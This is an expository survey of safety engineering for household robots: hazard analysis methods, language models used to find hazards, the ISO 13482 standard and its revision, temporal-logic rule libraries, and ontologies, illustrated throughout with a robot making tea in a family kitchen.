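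G(XRayOn → (PostureSteady ∧ ArmsStill ∧ PatientAgrees ∧ RadiographerConfirms))

Stefanakos and colleagues worked from expert judgement and a model of the procedure, because no clinic was using the robot yet. They rated severity in words such as "high" and "annoyance", and they regard the requirements as a starting point for testing. Nobody yet knows how many injuries these requirements would prevent, or which requirements are missing.

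### Encounters outside the robot's task

In 2011 a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory used SHARD on the design of a robot waiter, which would take orders and bring customers drinks from the bar. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) report in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* that the guide words worked well for errors inside the robot, but the team kept ending up discussing its surroundings. If a motor fault sent the waiter across the room too fast, the severity depended on whether it hit a chair or a child, and the guide words didn't lead anyone to ask what else might be in the room. The analysis included only the outside objects that the waiter's job involved. The researchers warn that guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer believes its assessment is complete too.

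The researchers distinguish mission interactions, which the robot needs for its job, from non-mission interactions, which it has to cope with just because it is there. They suggest that the second group may account for the great majority of what an autonomous robot must be able to handle. In the kitchen, the request for tea involves a kettle, a tap, a stove, a mug, a cloth and the parent, but the robot must also cope with the toddler, the pan lids, the dog and the tea towel. These remain when the job changes, since the dog is still underfoot when the robot folds laundry. However, "the great majority" is an impression from six discussion sessions, and the researchers did not count the two kinds of interaction.

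Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis is their attempt to fill this gap. Its guide words describe things a robot may encounter, rather than ways a plan may fail, as HAZOP's do. The analyst starts with the place itself: its areas, floor surfaces, fixed features such as doors and mirrors, and conditions such as light and temperature. The analyst then sorts objects by the shape a sensor would perceive: points, lines, surfaces and volumes. The analyst also divides volumes into those that cannot be moved, those that the robot or someone else could push, and those that move without purpose. The final category is agents, which are automatic machines, other robots, animals and people. For each item, the analyst records how the robot would interact with it, how that could go wrong, what would follow and what would reduce the risk.

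In the tea kitchen, "surface" might suggest water on the tiles and "line" the cable of a phone charger. A pan lid rolling across the floor is an object that moves without purpose. "Animals" brings in the dog. The robot has to walk past it, might not notice it, and could fall with a full kettle. One remedy is to check the floor before every step with a hot drink:

G(CarryingHotLiquid → FloorAheadClear)

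This covers the pan lids as well, although the analyst wrote it for the dog.

The Bristol researchers tried the method on three designs. Four people applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours, another group examined a search-and-rescue robot, and a master's student analysed a robot that guides residents around a care home. The student's list included full-height mirrors, spilt beads, exotic pets and children who deliberately play with the robot, most of which are unrelated to guiding residents. Workshop participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have overlooked, but they found the form confusing and ignored one of its columns. All three analyses were partial, and the student drew up the list without surveying a care home, so the trials show that people can use the method but not how many hazards it would miss.

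Dogramadzi and colleagues argue, correctly, that their categories are logically complete because everything in a room is either part of the background or an object. But this doesn't help much, because to complete the list of background features they had to add a category called "other features", which they admit gives the analyst no positive guidance. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, concede that the guide words lack any objective proof of completeness. They aim to show that analysts have considered every category, even if nobody can show that they found every instance. This could matter in a British court, where a developer may have to show that it did what was reasonably practicable. It gives the family less assurance, because most analysts who see the category "animals" will think of a dog,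 but they may not think of a hamster rolling around the kitchen in a plastic ball.

### Language models as analysts

The Bristol team held six sessions on the robot waiter from April to June. Although the robot delivered only one drink at a time, the team did not apply every guide word to every part of the design. Analyzing a household robot that accepts any request would take far more work, so engineers have good reason to use language models for some of it.

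In an early test in 2023, Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on two systems that human experts had already analysed in published work. The systems were automatic emergency braking in cars and electricity demand management. The researchers tried three methods. In the first, they asked ChatGPT for an STPA of the system. In the second, they took it through the steps one at a time without questioning its answers. In the third, which took the most work, experts studied each answer, added their own knowledge and used the result to write the next question.

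With a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the published analyses lacked, but it missed some that they contained. Both step-by-step approaches found everything on the experts' lists and more. The version in which experts checked each answer found the most, but it also took the most time and skill.

The researchers also compared three ways of phrasing the questions for 38 commands in the electricity system: plain questions, a general template for good prompts, and an STPA template based on the five parts of an unsafe control action. The STPA template raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over plain questions, but produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than the general template. At least with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the best phrasing therefore depends on whether an engineer wants a higher share of correct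 answers or a longer list.

The main result is less impressive than it sounds. In the best-performing arrangement, experts using ChatGPT did better than experts who had finished earlier without it, but a second team without ChatGPT might also have added to the first team's list. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data. The study covered only two systems and one version of the model, which is now long out of date.

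Language models can now draft every part of an STPA, from the losses to the constraints, and engineers have moved from asking a chatbot for hazards to building tools around a model. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes one such tool. According to the institute, the answers to a single request have no consistent structure, and a reviewer can't easily trace them back to the description of the system. Its Hazard Identification Tool first expands a short description into a fuller one with requirements, which an engineer reviews. After that review, the model proposes hazards with the help of safety documents. The tool finds these documents by having the model write an imaginary answer and searching for real texts that resemble it.

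Fraunhofer compared this procedure with an off-the-shelf model and with traditional expert workshops, using one limited manufacturing case in which people and machines work together. The tool's hazards were higher in quality and better structured than the off-the-shelf model's, and the experts had less work than in a workshop. But the result "still falls short of expert-only completeness". The abstract gives no counts, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

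In Qi and colleagues' study, by contrast, experts with ChatGPT found more than experts alone did, perhaps because the task was different. In an STPA of a braking system, the model only has to work through a fixed list of commands and a fixed list of ways each could go wrong. Finding hazards in a shared workspace also requires thinking of things that nobody put in the description. If that explains the difference, models should do well at considering "too early" and "too late" for every command to the kettle, and less well at noticing that a particular family keeps its tea towels on the oven door. Neither study tested a household robot. Models might do better in a home than in a factory, because they have presumably been trained on far more accounts of kitchen accidents than any engineer has read.

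### Whether analysts can describe the home beforehand

All these methods assume that someone can describe the robot's tasks and surroundings in advance. HAZOP-UML needs use cases, STPA needs a list of commands, and an environmental survey needs a known environment. The robots in the trials suited this assumption because each had a narrow set of duties, such as supporting a patient or carrying parts around a factory. A household robot may get requests that no analyst imagined. Suppose a parent asks it to descale the kettle with vinegar and is then called away, and an hour later a grandparent asks for tea. Neither request is dangerous by itself, and a hazard table for "make tea" would probably not include a kettle full of vinegar.

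Guide words are meant to take analysts beyond their own experience. In the walking frame analysis, they helped analysts identify the obstruction of medical staff, which the workshop had never mentioned. But the Bristol trials suggest that analysts still need to know the setting. The search-and-rescue analysis ran into difficulty because none of the researchers knew enough about rescue work to judge which hazards were real. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect fewer problems in domestic settings, which most people know well, but people mainly know homes like their own. An analyst applying "other than" will think of a toddler receiving the hot mug only if they remember that there may be a toddler, and someone who has never lived with one may not know that she will fetch a stool.

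Another option is to analyse skills instead of jobs. Lifting, carrying, pouring, heating and handing over are part of many household requests, and a rule about letting go of hot things applies whether the robot is making tea or soup. This would deal with much of the open-endedness. It wouldn't help with the vinegar, because each skill works as intended there and the danger comes from what an earlier job left behind.

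Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that hazard analysis at the design stage has limits. They think designers can credibly claim to have taken all reasonable steps for fairly simple robots, which do a few tasks in predictable places. As tasks and places multiply, analysis by hand becomes too expensive, so they conclude that the robot itself will have to recognize new features of its surroundings and work out how to deal with them safely. They suggest giving it the guide words to organize its search for hazards. This was a distant goal when they wrote, but a language model can now propose hazards for a scene as the robot enters it.

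Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, also doubt that designers can cover every scenario in advance, and they would have the robot ask for help. In one of their scenarios, a person sends the robot for medicine, and it finds several boxes, so it stops and checks which one the person wants. They also use STPA to look for errors the person might make during the handover, which is important when the person may have memory problems. Asking for help depends on the robot realizing that something is unclear, which is easy when it finds several boxes. It would be harder with a closed kettle full of vinegar, which looks exactly like one full of water.

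## What service-robot standards require

A manufacturer can base its hazard analysis on existing standards, in which committees have listed the hazards of earlier robots and agreed on how to deal with them. A standard provides definitions, a checklist of hazards, an outline of some limits, and a procedure for finding hazards the checklist omits. Standards are voluntary, but a company that claims to follow one must meet every requirement containing the word "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation.

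### The 2014 edition of ISO 13482

The main standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It deals in particular with three types of robot. A mobile servant robot, such as the tea-making robot, travels around to handle objects or exchange information. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's strength, as an exoskeleton or a powered walking aid does. A person carrier robot takes somebody to a destination. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

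Most of the standard's hazard headings concern the machine itself, including battery charging, stored energy, static electricity, the robot's shape, its motion, wear, and navigation errors. One heading, on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, is much broader. It would cover most of what could go wrong when a robot makes tea, because a robot with a sound battery and rounded edges can still decide to put the kettle in the wrong place.

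ISO warns that its list of hazards is not "all-inclusive" and requires the manufacturer to look for further hazards in each design. The manufacturer must particularly consider wrong decisions by the robot, differences in people's knowledge and physical condition, and uncertainty about the objects a mobile servant handles. It must also consider people and animals that suddenly jump in front of the robot, including from above, such as a cat jumping off a fridge.

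Designers deal with each hazard in a set order: inherently safe design, then safeguards, then information for use. For the kettle, safe design might mean supplying an insulated one with a locking lid. A safeguard might be a shield, or a function that stops the robot when somebody comes close. Information for use might be a warning in the manual to keep children out of the kitchen. BSI's brochure for consumers describes this last step as clearly marked controls, warnings about things like maximum weights, and a detailed manual in the language of the country. Warnings come last because the toddler can't read them and her parents may forget them.

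After taking these measures, the manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The acceptable level depends on the application and intended use, so the manufacturer has to justify its judgment for its own robot.

### What the revision changes

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is the draft of a second edition, which ISO circulated for comment and voting.

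| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Personal care robots, in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers | Stationary, mobile and wearable service robots, for personal or professional use |
| Carrying people | Covered | No requirements |
| What the scope protects | Mainly people, but also domestic animals and property where appropriate | Primarily people |
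| Cleaning robots and lawn mowers | Not excluded by name | Excluded where certain other standards cover them |
| New subjects | – | Cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts |

Under the 2014 edition, the robot's intended use determines which animals and property need protection. The draft's scope mentions neither, so a manufacturer that took its list of what to protect from the standard would add privacy but might leave out the family's dog. The draft also covers a robot with several intended uses even if only one is in scope, so a humanoid that fetches tea is still covered if it also vacuums.

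The revision has moved slowly. Voting on the draft ended in November 2024, and ISO registered a final draft in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as in the approval phase, which requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. ISO's August 2026 bulletin listed no final draft from its robotics committee among those sent out for voting in July. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar for manufacturers by the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that doesn't establish that ISO has published it. As of December 2026 publication remains unconfirmed, so the 2014 edition is the latest that a designer can safely treat as in force.

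### Other standards and EU law

Intertek also lists UL 3300 among the North American requirements for service robots. This standard, from the American safety organization UL, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A company that sells the same robot in North America and Europe may have to satisfy both documents.

Humanoids are harder to stop safely than wheeled robots. ISO 13482 defines a safe state as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard. A wheeled robot can often reach that state by cutting power to its motors, but a two-legged robot that does the same may fall on a toddler while holding a full kettle. ISO's project on robots that must balance actively, 25785-1, is for industrial robots. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (IEEE Humanoid Study Group, 2025) treats the risks specific to humanoids separately, as groundwork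 for standards that don't yet exist. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the rules for humanoids working without fences as far from ready.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft in April 2026, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its scope notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. In October 2026, China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

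European Union law gives manufacturers strong reasons to follow voluntary standards. Machinery law sets broad safety requirements and leaves most technical detail to standards. If the European Commission formally recognizes a standard, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The 2024 draft has one annex linking it to the existing Machinery Directive and another linking it to the directive's replacement, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, and robots that go on sale before then still come under the directive. Both laws require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

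### Turning a speed limit into a rule

ISO's 2014 edition defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a given point on the robot may reach without creating an unacceptable risk. It also defines a safeguarded space. When the robot detects a person, or anything else the standard protects, inside this space, it has to respond, for instance by slowing down. The two definitions combine into a rule in signal temporal logic:

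G(PersonInSafeguardedSpace → HandSpeed ≤ 0.25 m/s)

Few safety rules are easier to check than this one. Sensors in the joints give the speed of the hand, and a range sensor can detect that something has entered the space. The robot doesn't need to recognize people if it slows down for anything that comes close.

The protective stop space is closer to the robot, which must halt if someone enters it. A designer can calculate how large this space has to be. If the toddler runs at 2 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, she covers a metre in that time. The space must therefore extend at least a metre, plus the distance the robot travels while braking.

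The figure of 0.25 metres per second is only an illustration, and the standard doesn't set a universal one. ISO noted in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts. The standard mentions research on the pain tolerance of adults and says that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. For the speed at which people approach a machine, it refers to another standard, and a footnote tells designers to consider whether the data suit elderly people and children. The manufacturer therefore has to set the value itself and, if it borrows a number from elsewhere, show that the number is appropriate.

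A force limit also translates directly, at least while the robot's hand is empty. But a push that would be harmless from a padded palm could drive a kitchen knife into someone's arm. The limit has to change with what the robot is holding, so the robot must recognize the object and somebody must have decided how dangerous it is.

### Foreseeable misuse

The 2014 edition applies to robots that people use for their intended purpose or under conditions that can reasonably be foreseen. It also requires manufacturers to look for hazards arising from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", much as ISO/IEC's guide asks the writers of standards to do. A literal translation into temporal logic would be:

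G(ForeseeableMisuse → RiskAcceptable)

The formula is useless to a shield, because no sensor can detect either predicate. Somebody has to judge what is foreseeable long before the robot arrives in the kitchen. The duty falls on the manufacturer's staff, who have to imagine particular cases. A child might climb on the robot's back for a ride. A teenager might tell it to warm an aerosol can on the stove, or a tired parent might ask it to hold the baby in the bath. Once the staff have thought of a case, they can usually write a rule for it:

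G(ChildOnRobot → ¬RobotMoving)

ISO publishes a separate guide to applying the standard, with examples and extra help for people with little experience of risk assessment. An inspector can check that the manufacturer searched for misuse, recorded what it found and dealt with each entry, but it is harder to check that the search was good enough. Two manufacturers could follow the same procedure and produce different lists of misuses, and only one might include the aerosol can.

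Open-ended requests also make it harder to tell intended use from misuse. Riding on a robot vacuum cleaner is clearly misuse. But if a company sells a robot to do whatever the household asks, then slicing bread, sorting pills and watching a toddler for a minute are arguably intended uses. The company could write in the manual that the robot must not handle knives or be left alone with children, but this would be information for use, the weakest kind of protection, and many families would ignore it. Since the company can predict this, ignoring the manual is foreseeable misuse, and the company still has to deal with the hazard.

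### Knives, medicines and children

None of the hazard headings in the 2014 edition or the 2024 draft mentions knives, medicines or children. Suppose a robot gives a toddler her grandmother's heart tablets without hitting anyone, exceeding any speed limit or using much force. The heading on autonomous decisions covers this mistake in principle, but the designer still has to work out which objects the robot may hand to whom. Similarly, a limit on contact force helps the robot lift a child more gently, but the designer still has to decide whether it should lift her at all.

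Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes a related criticism in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety depends on both the machine and how the person and robot affect each other. If a robot moves towards an unsteady man in a corridor, he may step back and lose his balance, and his movement changes what the robot does next. Lee says the standard acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from this interaction. In his view, the revision leaves the hardest problems to non-binding guidance or later revisions.

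Lee also objects to who writes the rules. He says the working groups don't systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots. Committees have to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable, which he regards as value judgements as much as engineering decisions. He gives no figures on who sits on the committees, but the 2014 edition offers some support for his concern, since ISO recognized that it lacked adequate numerical data on elderly people. BSI's notice of the revision describes its purpose largely from the industry's side, as setting realistic requirements for each type of robot, based on manufacturers' experience of certification and the limits of the parts market. Requirements that are realistic for a manufacturer may not be the ones a frail resident would choose, though the notice doesn't show that the committee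 ignored older people.

A defender of the standard can reply that it is meant to prescribe a process, not to list every household danger. ISO expressly requires manufacturers to identify the hazards of each design because no committee could list them all. Such a list would also become outdated, since the first edition was already 12 years old in 2026. Sárosi's review found that the adaptation of key safety standards was lagging behind the technology, even without having to list individual dangers such as knives and pill bottles.

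The reply is persuasive for a robot with a fixed job, such as the motorized walking frame. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose robot, because the process relies on hazard analysis, and the manufacturer can't describe all of the robot's tasks in advance.

A committee could require more than a process without listing every case. It might require tests with classes of objects, such as sharp, hot and poisonous ones, and with people who crawl, shuffle or use a walking frame. This would fit Lee's advice to check that a robot stays safe across the full range of human conditions it will meet. The tests would need pass marks, and the committee would have to state whose walking speed and whose tolerance of risk it had used to set them.

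## Rule libraries written by experts

Researchers who want to run a robot now can't wait for a committee to decide which objects count as sharp, hot or poisonous, so they write the rules themselves. Some write a few general principles in ordinary language, while others write libraries of formulas about kinds of objects.

### Short general lists

The best-known short list is the three laws that Asimov's robot obeys in "Runaround". In order of priority, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey orders, and must protect itself. These laws settle very little in the tea kitchen, and none of them protects the dog. Putting the kettle on a low table injures nobody immediately, so the robot would have to predict whether the toddler will reach for it, and the laws don't specify how likely a scald must be before they forbid the action. The clause on inaction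 demands too much. A robot that took it literally might never make tea, because it could always do something more useful to keep the toddler from harm.

Google DeepMind researchers adapted Asimov's laws for real robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots in four office buildings. The robots made about 77,000 attempts over seven months. The models used a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language. Its foundational rules follow Asimov's, but the researchers dropped the clause on inaction. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because they worried that people might ask for things that would damage the robots. Three safety rules ban tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. Two other rules ban lifting anything heavier than a book and attempting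 tasks that need two arms. The last rule requires the robot to follow the human's command, if there is one.

These rules would forbid the robot to use an electric kettle but allow a stovetop kettle over a gas flame, as long as it weighed no more than a book. The ban on tasks involving living things is ambiguous. If it covers the parent who drinks the tea, the robot can't make tea at all, but if it covers only people the robot touches, it doesn't protect the toddler on the floor. An example in the researchers' own prompt has the same problem. Someone asks the robot to pour the kettle it is holding into a plant, and the model answer is to accept this as watering the plants, even though a plant is a living thing and nothing in the example shows whether the kettle is hot.

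The constitution still helped. The researchers set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without rules, only 18% of the tasks the model proposed were safe and feasible. With the constitution in the prompt, 70% were, and a second check against the constitution raised this to 83%. In a sample from ordinary scenes, however, the check rejected only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues also used force limits, emergency stop buttons and human supervisors, and removed unsafe objects from the rooms. Their language models are now long out of date, but the word "involving" would still be ambiguous to a better model.

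### Rules about categories of objects

Zhan and colleagues avoid such wording by writing temporal-logic rules about categories of objects. Their SENTINEL framework starts with a safety database, in which one expert tags each kind of object with its risks and another checks the tags. Ovens, microwaves and stoves are tagged as dangerous appliances, computers and televisions as sophisticated electronics, and water and oil as liquids. The tags don't depend on the task, so oil has the same tag whether the robot is frying or dusting.

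Four experts in simulation and temporal logic then write templates, which are formulas with categories in place of particular objects. Engineers also call these specification patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) bases its own patterns partly on a 1999 catalogue and partly on 22 patterns for robot missions, such as visiting or avoiding a place. SENTINEL's templates are about hazards. This one concerns fire:

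G(On(FireSource) → ¬NextTo(Flammable, FireSource))

Other templates forbid leaving sharp things on seats, putting unclean food in a cooker, or opening an oven that is on without oven mitts. A program, Spot, checks that the formulas are grammatical. For each scene, the framework takes the list of objects present and fills in the templates with every object that has a matching tag. Human annotators add an English version of each rule.

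In one of the researchers' cooking examples, the scene has two foods, pasta and salt, and three cookers, a microwave, an oven and a pot. The template about unclean food produces six rules, one for each pairing of food and cooker. Another template, which requires dangerous appliances to be turned off eventually, produces four, for the microwave, oven, stove fan and toaster.

Suppose the experts apply three templates to the tea kitchen. They have tagged three fire sources (the stove, a candle and the toaster), five flammable things (the tea towel, kitchen paper, a cereal box, a wooden spoon and the curtain), four liquids and two electronic devices. The last column of the table shows how many rules there are if they forget to tag the stove as a fire source.

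| Template | Matching objects | Rules | Rules without the stove's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flammable next to a fire source that is on | 3 fire sources × 5 flammable things | 15 | 10 |
| A fire source that is on must eventually be off | 3 fire sources | 3 | 2 |
| No liquid next to electronics | 4 liquids × 2 devices | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 26 | 20 |

If the stove isn't tagged as a fire source, the robot could light it beside the tea towel and leave it burning without breaking any of the 20 remaining rules. Forgetting to tag the tea towel would remove only three rules. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the 20 rules, so it makes more sense to review the tags. Even then, a reviewer could easily overlook the missing fire-source tag if the stove was already tagged as a dangerous appliance.

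The same arithmetic makes a library easy to extend. If the family buys a camping stove, one tag adds six rules. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tags in a similar way, so that a rag and a sponge both count as cleaning tools. Some of its rules also depend on what the robot is about to do, since a dusty plate is harmless until the robot plans to put food on it. As the robot looks around, a model that interprets images adds newly seen objects to a record of the scene, so the rules can apply to objects that no expert listed, but the protection depends on the model recognizing them correctly.

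### Rules for handling objects

A robot could obey all 26 rules and still drop a kettle. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has ten templates, in eight categories, for what a robot does with its arm and gripper. They draw on a US workplace safety manual and the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code.

| Category | What the templates require |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | Avoid unsafe contact |
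| Grasp stability | Hold an object steadily until releasing it |
| Release stability | A released object must come to rest without rolling, falling or spilling |
| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, touch nothing clean until sanitized |
| Start of an action | Begin only when it is safe, for example when the burner is free |
| Mechanisms | If a door or drawer hits something, back off and return it to a safe position |
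| Containment | Whatever the robot pours or transfers must end up in the intended container |
| Enclosures and access | Reach in only when the door is fully open, let go only when the object is inside, and put nothing into an occupied microwave |

These templates also rely on tags. The researchers' database covers 262 kinds of objects and fixtures and 60 properties, such as fragile or microwavable. Some tags come from the simulator's data and some from fixed rules, such as one that tags uncooked meat as raw. The researchers added others with a language model's help and verified them.

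They tested seven policies, trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Five policies attempted 50 simulated kitchen tasks, and all seven attempted 40 simpler tabletop tasks. In the kitchens, each policy broke at least one rule in 29–42% of its attempts, compared with 3–27% on the tabletop. The average rate in the kitchens rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest.

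The researchers also counted violations per opportunity, because a robot that never picks up a kettle has no chance to drop it. More successful policies broke fewer rules per opportunity on the tabletop, but success and violations had no clear relationship in the kitchens. In one comparison, better training raised a policy's success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but it still broke a rule at about 5% of opportunities.

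Describing the rules to a policy in words did little to prevent violations. In an exploratory test, adding a long prompt covering all eight categories reduced the share of attempts with a violation only from 71.8% to 65.1%, while the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. This policy had learned to follow short task instructions, so the result may not apply to models that reason in language.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 household tasks designed to test safety rules and reports violations in 6–21% of successful attempts. Policies without training on these tasks looked 78–83% safe, mainly because they often touched nothing. When they engaged with the task, they broke a rule 30–54% of the time.

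### Checking the experts' work

Exact rules can give a robot's planner useful feedback. Zhan and colleagues let a language-model agent revise its plans after a check. The share of safe attempts rose by 10.8 percentage points when the check used formulas, and by 5.2 points when another language model did the checking. That model missed or misidentified nearly 83% of the unsafe attempts. The formula checker took about a second to check 500 rules, so large libraries don't slow it down much.

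But an exact rule can be exactly wrong, and experts may notice only when they run it. Huang and colleagues give their template for a stable grasp as an example:

G(ObjectGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjectReleased))

A robot that is still holding the kettle correctly when the recording ends has broken this rule, because U requires the release to happen. If the kettle slips out of the gripper and lands, the software may mistake the slip for a release, in which case the robot passes. The researchers replaced the template with two rules, one for whether the object moves with the hand and one for whether the robot meant to let go. They eventually turned the ten templates into 20 working rules.

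A reviewer then examined recordings of people operating the robots by remote control, checking all 81 violations the software had flagged and 19 cases where it had found none. The reviewer agreed with every verdict. This is good evidence that flagged violations are real, but weaker evidence that the software catches most violations, and this kind of check can't reveal a missing rule.

Programs can also check whether rules are consistent with each other, although this is less useful than it sounds. Two of SENTINEL's templates are:

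G(StoveOn → X OnTop(SaucePan, Stove))

G(StoveOn → X OnTop(CoffeePot, Stove))

If both rules go into one specification, the robot may light the stove for the kettle only if it also puts a saucepan and a coffee pot on the stove, which is impossible with one burner. A basic consistency check would still pass the two rules, because a robot that never lights the stove obeys both. To find the problem, the authors would have to tell the program how many pots fit on the stove and have it check whether the robot can still make tea.

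### What the libraries leave out

Expert libraries tend to cover what the experts thought of and what their simulator contains. SENTINEL's test scenes include 75 of the 115 kinds of objects in the simulator AI2-THOR, and the researchers don't claim to cover every hazard there. SENTINEL prints 13 templates from its full library. None of these, and none of SafeManip's ten, mentions a child or an animal.

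The simulator can also distort a rule that the experts did think of. SafeManip's kitchen simulator has no action for sanitizing, so once a robot has handled raw chicken, it can't handle a clean plate without breaking the hygiene rule. The cloth rule from the first section would have the same problem there, because ClothCleaned could never become true. SafeManip's collision rule counts only contact that lasts more than a second, regardless of force. This sensibly leaves out light grazes, but also leaves out a hard knock that lasts half a second. On the tabletop tasks, six of the 20 rules never applied, partly because there was no raw food and no tap.

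Some rules are right for most jobs and wrong for a few. Zhan and colleagues require a robot to keep a lit candle at least half a metre from anything flammable, but they point out that somebody may want a lit candle on a table with flammable things on it. A robot carrying a birthday cake with lit candles to a table with paper napkins would break the rule however careful it was. They also tried a simple shield that put the candle out whenever the robot saw something flammable nearby. It failed in most of the 20 candle tasks, often because a towel or toilet paper was out of view.

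There is little evidence on whether experts agree. In SENTINEL's procedure, one expert checks another's tags. This produces an agreed database but doesn't measure how often two experts working separately would choose the same tags. They might easily disagree about whether a wooden spoon is flammable enough to tag.

Libraries also need upkeep. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert rules become outdated as developers change a robot's models and tools, and that experts don't have time to keep revising them. Its program edits expert rules using recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In tests on software agents and robot-like agents, it cut false alarms by up to 94%, so the original rules had been blocking a lot of harmless behaviour. But the program can only recombine predicates from a fixed list of 16 to 24 for each type of agent. If the experts never wrote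 a predicate for a child being nearby, the program can't produce the kettle rule, even from many recordings of toddlers being scalded.

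## Ontologies and commonsense knowledge bases as sources of object hazards

In SENTINEL, experts tagged each kind of object by hand, and a forgotten tag could remove several rules without anyone noticing. An ontology lets a program infer some of these tags. It formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and their properties and relations, and it includes axioms, which are statements that hold for every member of a kind. A program can reason over this description to infer facts that nobody entered (*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, 2018). Programmers often store the facts as triples, such as "bleach – is a – disinfectant", and call a linked collection of triples a knowledge graph.

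### From a bottle to a rule

Suppose the robot, while tidying the bathroom, picks up a bottle of a brand that didn't exist when the robot left the factory. It could reach a rule about the bottle in five steps.

| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This bottle has a certain barcode | The robot's camera |
| 2 | Products with that barcode are household bleach | A product database |
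| 3 | Household bleach is a corrosive cleaner | The ontology |
| 4 | Corrosive cleaners must stay out of children's reach | A safety rule |
| 5 | The coffee table is 45 centimetres high, and a toddler can reach anything below a metre | The robot's map and a figure chosen by the designer |

It follows that the robot must not leave the bottle on the coffee table:

G(LetsGoOfBottle → ¬BottleOnCoffeeTable)

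Nobody wrote this rule, and the same steps produce similar rules for the bedside table and the edge of the bath. Adding the fact that drain cleaner is a corrosive cleaner extends all of these rules to it.

Step 4 still has to come from a person, because facts about chemistry don't imply that anyone must do anything. An ontology can apply a safety rule to thousands of products, but it can't supply the original rule. If any of the other steps is missing, the robot reaches no conclusion about the bottle and gives no sign that it should have reached one.

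### What robot ontologies contain on danger

KnowRob, a knowledge system for household robots, dates from 2009. A 2020 review, *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics*, called it the most comprehensive knowledge base for robots. Its early versions followed Cyc, a large hand-built collection of everyday knowledge. According to KnowRob's *Ontologies* page, it now has three layers. The most abstract defines very general concepts and has no entry for a fork or a dish. The second, SOMA, describes everyday activities, and KnowRob's own layer adds robot terms such as "sensor". These layers provide a vocabulary for stating that bleach is corrosive, but the fact must come from another source.

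Pomarlan and Porzel (2022), in *Narrative Objects*, built one such supplement on top of SOMA. It has 22,527 classes of objects and records their dispositions, meaning what each object can do and what someone can do to it. A robot can query it for things that burn and get 209 answers, including albums and anthracite. It also lists 714 things that can spill. After about ten seconds of preparation, each query takes less than a millisecond. These lists could fill in SENTINEL's "flammable" and "liquid" tags, but a disposition alone doesn't make an object hazardous, since an album that can burn is dangerous only near a flame.

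IEEE 1872-2015, a standard for robot ontologies published by the engineers' association IEEE, contains even less about danger. According to *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (2022), its core defines a robot, a robot group and a robot system, and other parts cover positions, components and concepts such as the physical environment. *A generic ontology and recovery protocols for Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) systems* (2020) points out that the standard includes humans only for semi-autonomous robots, so it gives a designer little help in stating that a child might drink something. A 2021 extension, IEEE 1872.2, covers autonomous robots, but the full ontology was not publicly available in 2022.

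PAL Robotics' *Knowledge and reasoning* documentation describes commercial robots that come with the OpenRobots ontology and a program that draws inferences from it. The customer's software can then add facts about the robot's surroundings.

### Commonsense graphs

*From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) found that most of the robot knowledge bases it reviewed relied on general collections such as ConceptNet, WordNet and Cyc for everyday facts. Most of this borrowed knowledge had no connection to anything the robots could perceive.

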